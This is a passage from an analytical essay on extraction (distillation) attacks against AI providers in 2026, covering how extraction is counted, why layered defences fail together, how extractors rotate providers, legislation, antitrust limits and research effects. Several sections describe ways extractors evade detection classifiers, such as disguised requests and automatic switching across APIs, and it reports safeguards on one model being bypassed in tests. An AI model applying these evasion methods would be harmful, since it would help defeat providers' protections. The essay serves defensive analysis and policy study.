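Undetected extraction could also change the result. Suppose extractors took 100 million reasoning tokens a day before the new defences, and Anthropic recognised 90 million of them. The defences then cut the recognised part by 99%, to 0.9 million. If the other 10 million continue unnoticed, total extraction falls by only 89%. If some extractors learn to avoid recognition and the unnoticed part grows to 30 million, the total falls by only 69%, while Anthropic's figure stays at 99%.

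Anthropic presumably found the remaining 1 to 10% after it got through, so the company must have some way of finding extraction that its filters missed. It could test that method by having outside testers extract a known number of traces and checking how many it later found. If it found 600 out of 1,000, it would know to scale up its estimate of what gets through.

KultureGeek notes that the result has had no independent audit. Anthropic admits that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

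Even with a perfectly accurate count, Anthropic couldn't tell why extraction fell. If DeepSeek and Moonshot moved to OpenAI's models, as The Information's anonymous sources claimed, the count would drop just as if they had given up. A large fall at one provider is therefore compatible with OpenAI's argument and may even be evidence for it.

### What extractors could do with the rest

The table applies Anthropic's percentages to three of the campaigns it disclosed. It generously treats every exchange as a usable reasoning trace.

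| Campaign | Exchanges | If 10% got through | If 1% got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before 23 February | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| MiniMax, before 23 February | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Alibaba, May–July | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.5 million |

The 1,500 in DeepSeek's row is more than the 1,000 traces that the *s1* team trained on, but that team selected its traces from about 59,000. An extractor left with 1,500 would also have to decide what to use them for. An equal split among the five skills that Moonshot allegedly wanted in February would give 300 per skill.

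At 10%, DeepSeek would have 15,000 responses, as many as Zhang and colleagues used for their best maths result. Even at 1%, a campaign of Alibaba's size would collect nearly twice the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1.

These figures are based on extractors sending as many requests as before, which is harder when providers ban accounts and charge for blocked requests. Still, a defence that removes a fixed percentage of what extractors collect hurts small extractors most. A company that can send a hundred times as many requests can make up for a 99% loss, if it can get enough accounts.

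### Why layers of defence overlap

A provider might hope that several mediocre defences add up to a very good one. Suppose a set of heuristics, a classifier and a review of accounts each stop 80% of extraction. If they failed independently, the share that got past all three would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Here, independence means that the classifier does as well on extraction requests that the heuristics missed as on extraction requests in general. That is unlikely, because what makes a request hard for one defence to detect often makes it hard for the others. For example, the customer questions that Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude could have got past all three layers because real people wrote them.

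Suppose that out of 1,000 extraction requests, 800 are crude and 200 are well disguised. Each layer stops 95% of the crude ones but only 20% of the disguised ones. Tested alone, each layer therefore stops 800 of the 1,000 requests, or 80%, as before. The table shows what happens when the provider uses the layers one after another.

| Layer | Crude requests reaching it | Disguised requests reaching it | Share of these it stops |
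|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifier | 40 | 160 | 35% |
| Account review | 2 | 128 | 21% |

About 102 requests (10%) get through, almost all of them disguised. That is nearly thirteen times as many as would get through if the layers were independent.

Extractors can also learn which requests fail, and they seem to be looking for what works. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the joint advisory of 8 September, describes "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If extractors disguised every request, 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would get through the same three layers.

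The provider gains more from a layer that uses different evidence from the other layers. Suppose the account review in the example looked only at payment details. Rewording a prompt doesn't hide a shared payment card, so the review could catch disguised requests as often as crude ones. If it stopped 80% of both, about 26 of the 1,000 requests would get through instead of 102.

For the same reason, multiplying separate success rates is a poor way to estimate how safe a provider is. OpenAI's automated test at least measured its defences working together.

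### How extractors move

The automatic switching that helps resellers survive bans can also move an extractor to another provider. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies describe centralised systems that choose among APIs, cloud providers and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one connection) based on availability and quotas. Such a system can handle a banned account like any other unavailable service and send its requests elsewhere.

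Some attackers who switch providers are still using Claude, because cloud companies also sell access to it. Anthropic can deal with this without help from OpenAI or Google, but it needs the cloud companies to apply equally strong checks. The Tribune reports that Anthropic stresses the need to collaborate with cloud platforms and other model makers.

An extractor can also move to another model from the same provider. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, it used two other models instead, one of which was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for blocking extraction covers Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, according to KultureGeek. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Alibaba allegedly targeted, are not on that list. Anthropic plans to add the classifier to any future model powerful enough to attract extractors, but as long as it sells older models with weaker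 protection, extractors may use those instead.

There is plenty of evidence that extractors use several providers. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that US agencies accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models. They also accused Moonshot of using GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Fable for Kimi K3. According to Help Net Security, the agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop chain-of-thought reasoning.

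A company that uses several providers hasn't necessarily switched from one to another, though. The July campaign against OpenAI came before Anthropic began restricting new accounts on 31 August, so that restriction can't have prompted it. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies try to distil the best capabilities of each American model. If a company already takes all it can from every provider, then when Anthropic blocks it, it loses what it was getting from Claude and gains nothing more from OpenAI.

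OpenAI's argument is more convincing for an extractor that has a fixed need, such as a million graded answers, and will buy them from whichever provider it can. Zhipu's reported switch to models with weaker safeguards fits this description, but that is Anthropic's account of its own adversary. The only other reported case of extractors leaving because of stronger defences comes from The Information's anonymous sources. A rise in extraction at OpenAI in the weeks after Anthropic tightened its defences would be better evidence. To detect it, the two companies would have to count extraction in the same way, and so far they have published figures for different things.

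### Whether another teacher is as good

How much an extractor loses by switching providers depends on what it wants the teacher model to do. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most distillation uses a model to process and refine data the developer already has. Many APIs can do this work, although one tends to be best. For some capabilities, however, quickly distilling data from the leading model in that area can bring "massive performance boosts".

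Suppose the leading model's outputs are worth 100 to an extractor and the runner-up's are worth 98, as they might be for cleaning up text. If the leader's defences reduce the value of its outputs to 5, the extractor can switch to the runner-up and lose only 2. If the runner-up's outputs are worth 60, as they might be for a difficult cyber task, the extractor loses 40. The leader's defences then help even if the runner-up has none, but the extractor would lose another 55 if the runner-up also reduced the value of its outputs to 5.

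MiniMax moved quickly to a new Claude model, which suggests that the choice of teacher model matters to extractors. If the older model had been nearly as useful, MiniMax would have had no reason to hurry.

The age of the teacher matters for the same reason. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo, cites a British government assessment that frontier capabilities double every four months and that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind the US frontier. At that rate, a teacher L months behind has 2^(−L/4) of the leader's capability, or half at four months and a quarter at eight. The training value of its answers needn't fall in proportion, because it depends on the task. A model from last winter can probably mark an explanation of warfarin and ibuprofen as well as the newest one, but it would be much less help in teaching a student to do something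 no model could do then.

An extractor also keeps the data it has already collected. New defences protect only Claude's future outputs, so their effect will grow as the old data goes out of date.

Open-weight models are another alternative, and often a lawful one. Anyone can download one and run it privately, so its developer can't hide its reasoning, limit requests or close accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) notes that many of these models, including Chinese ones, have permissive licences. White House policy recognises that distillation has a legitimate role in developing open-weight models.

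These teacher models are improving quickly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Zhipu's model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits. A company that wants to teach a student model these skills can now use GLM-5.3 instead of an American API.

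If Zhipu did train GLM-5.3 partly on American models' outputs, anyone who distils GLM-5.3 benefits indirectly from that extraction. Just Security calls this a "distillation cascade" and cites research suggesting that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through open-weight releases. One successful extractor may be enough to supply many companies, and American providers can't do anything about the later copying.

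But an open-weight model is little help as a teacher to a company that already has the best open-weight model. Zhipu already has GLM-5.3, so to catch up with Claude it needs either a stronger teacher or its own research. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for defending against Zhipu or Moonshot less than the case for defending against companies further behind.

### What providers could share

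OpenAI's argument suggests that all the providers should defend themselves together. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft, to share information on preventing extraction.

Providers that share records can detect patterns that none of them would see alone. The joint advisory lists round-the-clock activity on an account as one sign of extraction. But an extractor's software could use Claude until its quota runs out, switch to GPT for the next eight hours, and then switch to Gemini. Each provider would see eight hours of activity followed by a break, much like a normal working day. The continuous activity would be visible only in the three providers' combined records.

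Sharing information can also save time. If a reseller opens 400 accounts with each of three providers using the same payment cards, the first provider to notice could warn the others, who could check their own records. The reseller could respond by using separate cards and network addresses for each provider, but this would make its accounts more expensive.

A provider should not ban a customer automatically because a competitor warns that it has banned them. Suppose 1 in 100 new accounts belongs to an extractor, and extractors are 200 times as likely as honest customers to have been banned elsewhere. A ban elsewhere then raises the probability that a new account belongs to an extractor from 1% to 67%. But if only 1 in 10,000 established customers is an extractor, the probability for an established customer with the same ban is just 2%. If each provider acted on such warnings without its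 own review, a customer banned by mistake at one could lose access to all of them on the same day.

Aggregators and cloud companies may have the most useful records, because extractors use them to reach several models at once. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies want intelligence sharing to include both, so that investigators can connect activity across them. More broadly, the agencies call for "a coordinated response across the AI ecosystem", including allied countries, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. But an aggregator earns money from each request it passes on and loses nothing when someone copies Claude, so it has less reason than Anthropic to look closely at its best customers.

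### The White House memorandum

The White House had already committed, in its memorandum of 23 April (NSTM-4), to tell American AI companies who is attempting large-scale extraction and how, to help them coordinate with each other, and to develop good defensive practice with them. Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called this the first major American response to the industry's complaints.

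Intelligence agencies could tell a provider things that its own traffic may not reveal, such as who owns a shell company or which laboratory paid a reseller. The agencies' advisory in September did some of this by naming companies and describing their methods.

The memorandum is much vaguer about punishment. It contains a promise to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but IAPS complains that it names no mechanism. IAPS also wants the government to consider distillation when it decides on exports of advanced chips and on rentals of such chips by Chinese companies outside China.

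### H.R. 8283

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a more detailed proposal, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed-source, American-owned models. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later.

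The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had carried out extraction attacks and which resellers had supplied fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and update its assessment annually for three years. A government committee would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could also freeze their property.

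According to IAPS, the committee moved responsibility for the assessment from the State Department to the Commerce Department. But a 30 June summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, still names the Secretary of State. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost at $35 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress appropriates the money.

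When Just Security discussed it in the spring, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature. Congress might add it to the annual defence authorisation bill. FDD Action's June summary still listed the proposal as a House bill.

Sanctions would avoid one difficulty in OpenAI's argument, because an extractor would face the same punishment whichever American model it had copied and couldn't escape it by switching from Claude to GPT. Naming resellers could also help, since several extractors buy from the same resellers and a single reseller may sell several providers' models. But a sanctioned reseller can open under another name, as a banned account holder does. The bill covers certain majority-owned affiliates, which should make this harder for large companies.

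It is less certain whether the threat would change anyone's behaviour. Just Security argues that the president's freedom to hold back gives the United States bargaining power, but acknowledges that past American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft have been disappointing. An extractor that expects a similar response will probably continue.

### Antitrust limits

Competitors who agree on which customers to turn away risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about what the law allows was limiting the information the companies shared about distillation.

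According to a Just Security article, courts would probably allow rivals to exchange narrow security information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks. But companies' lawyers would have to consider each case, and cautious lawyers would slow the exchange. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance.

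Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014, the two agencies said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. Just Security proposes the same two steps for AI. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary channel between companies and the government but, as IAPS points out, it doesn't address the antitrust problem. IAPS suggests first investigating whether antitrust law really prevents useful cooperation.

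The danger to competition depends on what the companies share or agree to do. Competition suffers very little if OpenAI sends Anthropic a reseller's network addresses and Anthropic decides for itself how to respond. If the two agree never to serve any start-up that trains its own models, they are protecting their market. A legal exemption covering both kinds of cooperation would be worse than having no exemption.

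### Self-interest and the providers' own training data

Critics have reason to doubt the providers' motives, since every extractor a provider stops is also a competitor. Fudan University sees the American measures as a sign of unease over China's progress, especially its open-source models. Anthropic has long supported export controls, which also hold back its Chinese rivals, and it used its February disclosure to argue for them.

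The providers reply that extraction is dangerous as well as expensive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that copying a model's capabilities without its safety measures makes misuse more likely. GLM-5.3 is the best example so far. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

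The danger seems real, even if Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, since the US government also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities highly. But safety doesn't explain everything the providers forbid. The ban on building competitors protects revenue whether or not it also protects the public. A European company that trained a rival model on Claude's outputs would break Anthropic's terms even if it gave the model excellent safeguards.

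Anthropic says it has turned away revenue from extractors. A company might do this out of concern for safety, or to avoid losing much more revenue to a cheap copy later. A company with either motive could share attack data. The motive matters more when providers ask for sanctions or an exemption from antitrust law, because the public then bears some of the burden.

KultureGeek points out that the providers trained their own models on huge collections of text, including some whose use authors and publishers contest, and now strongly protect their outputs from reuse. It cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. American companies have copied each other as well. According to Engadget, OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using output from OpenAI's models to train xAI's models.

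Providers can argue that extraction differs from their own training on public web pages, because an extractor accepts a contract and then breaks it, usually through fake accounts, while someone who trains on a public page may have agreed to nothing. That difference is real, but it doesn't justify training on pirated books. The providers' own practices don't make it acceptable to steal API keys, either. Comparing extraction with providers' training is more useful as an argument against giving providers special protection. H.R. 8283 would punish foreign companies for extracting from American models, but it wouldn't apply to an American company that copied another, or give authors any new protection from foreign or American companies.

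### Open research

Joint defences could do more harm to researchers than separate ones. If Anthropic flags an academic studying distillation, she can move her experiment to OpenAI or Google, but she may lose that option if the three companies exchange lists of suspicious accounts. Exchanging only evidence of fraud, such as stolen cards or forged documents, would avoid most of this problem, since it wouldn't implicate an academic working under her own name.

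Sanctions could also cause problems for researchers and businesses that use open-weight models from some of the accused companies. Just Security says that freezing a laboratory's assets would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on its models. Researchers who rely on DeepSeek's public reasoning traces could face similar questions. American cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had ties to a listed laboratory, and industry groups have already complained about the burden.

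Just Security suggests that licences and notice periods could reduce the disruption. IAPS wants to bar federal agencies from using the accused companies' models, but would exempt research and national security work. Even so, if sanctions led Chinese companies to stop publishing their weights, researchers would lose some of the strongest models whose full reasoning they can inspect.

### How much distillation explains

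All these measures are based on the assumption that extraction greatly helps the companies that do it. Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The agencies called distillation the core of those companies' strategy. But Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. It hopes the assessments required by H.R. 8283 would provide this information.

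Interconnects calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", with large gains in some capabilities and not in others. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios of the White House conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals. In his memorandum, quoted by ASIS International, he wrote that they may appear comparable only "on select benchmarks", though at a fraction of the cost.

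Help Net Security reports that the agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. But such data can be cheap. A million responses would cost $17,300 at the 1.73 cents that Zhang and colleagues paid for each, and only $200,000 even at 20 cents each. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if it refers to what American companies spent on building the models that were distilled. In that case, DeepSeek may have benefited from other companies' research, but the complaint doesn't establish how much.

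Supporters of tighter controls also disagree about how extraction relates to chips. FDD Action says that China gets round chip controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Both may be partly right, since distillation can reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability but still require a lot.

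The new defences may show how much the accused companies relied on distillation. If extraction from Claude has really fallen by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI's defences now work as well as its own tests suggest, these companies have lost most of their access to hidden reasoning from two of the strongest families of models. If their next models fall further behind, distillation was probably important. If their models keep up, the companies may never have needed it much, or they may have found another model to distil from, or they may be relying on grades and ordinary answers that the new defences don't protect. Only the companies' own training records would show which explanation is right.
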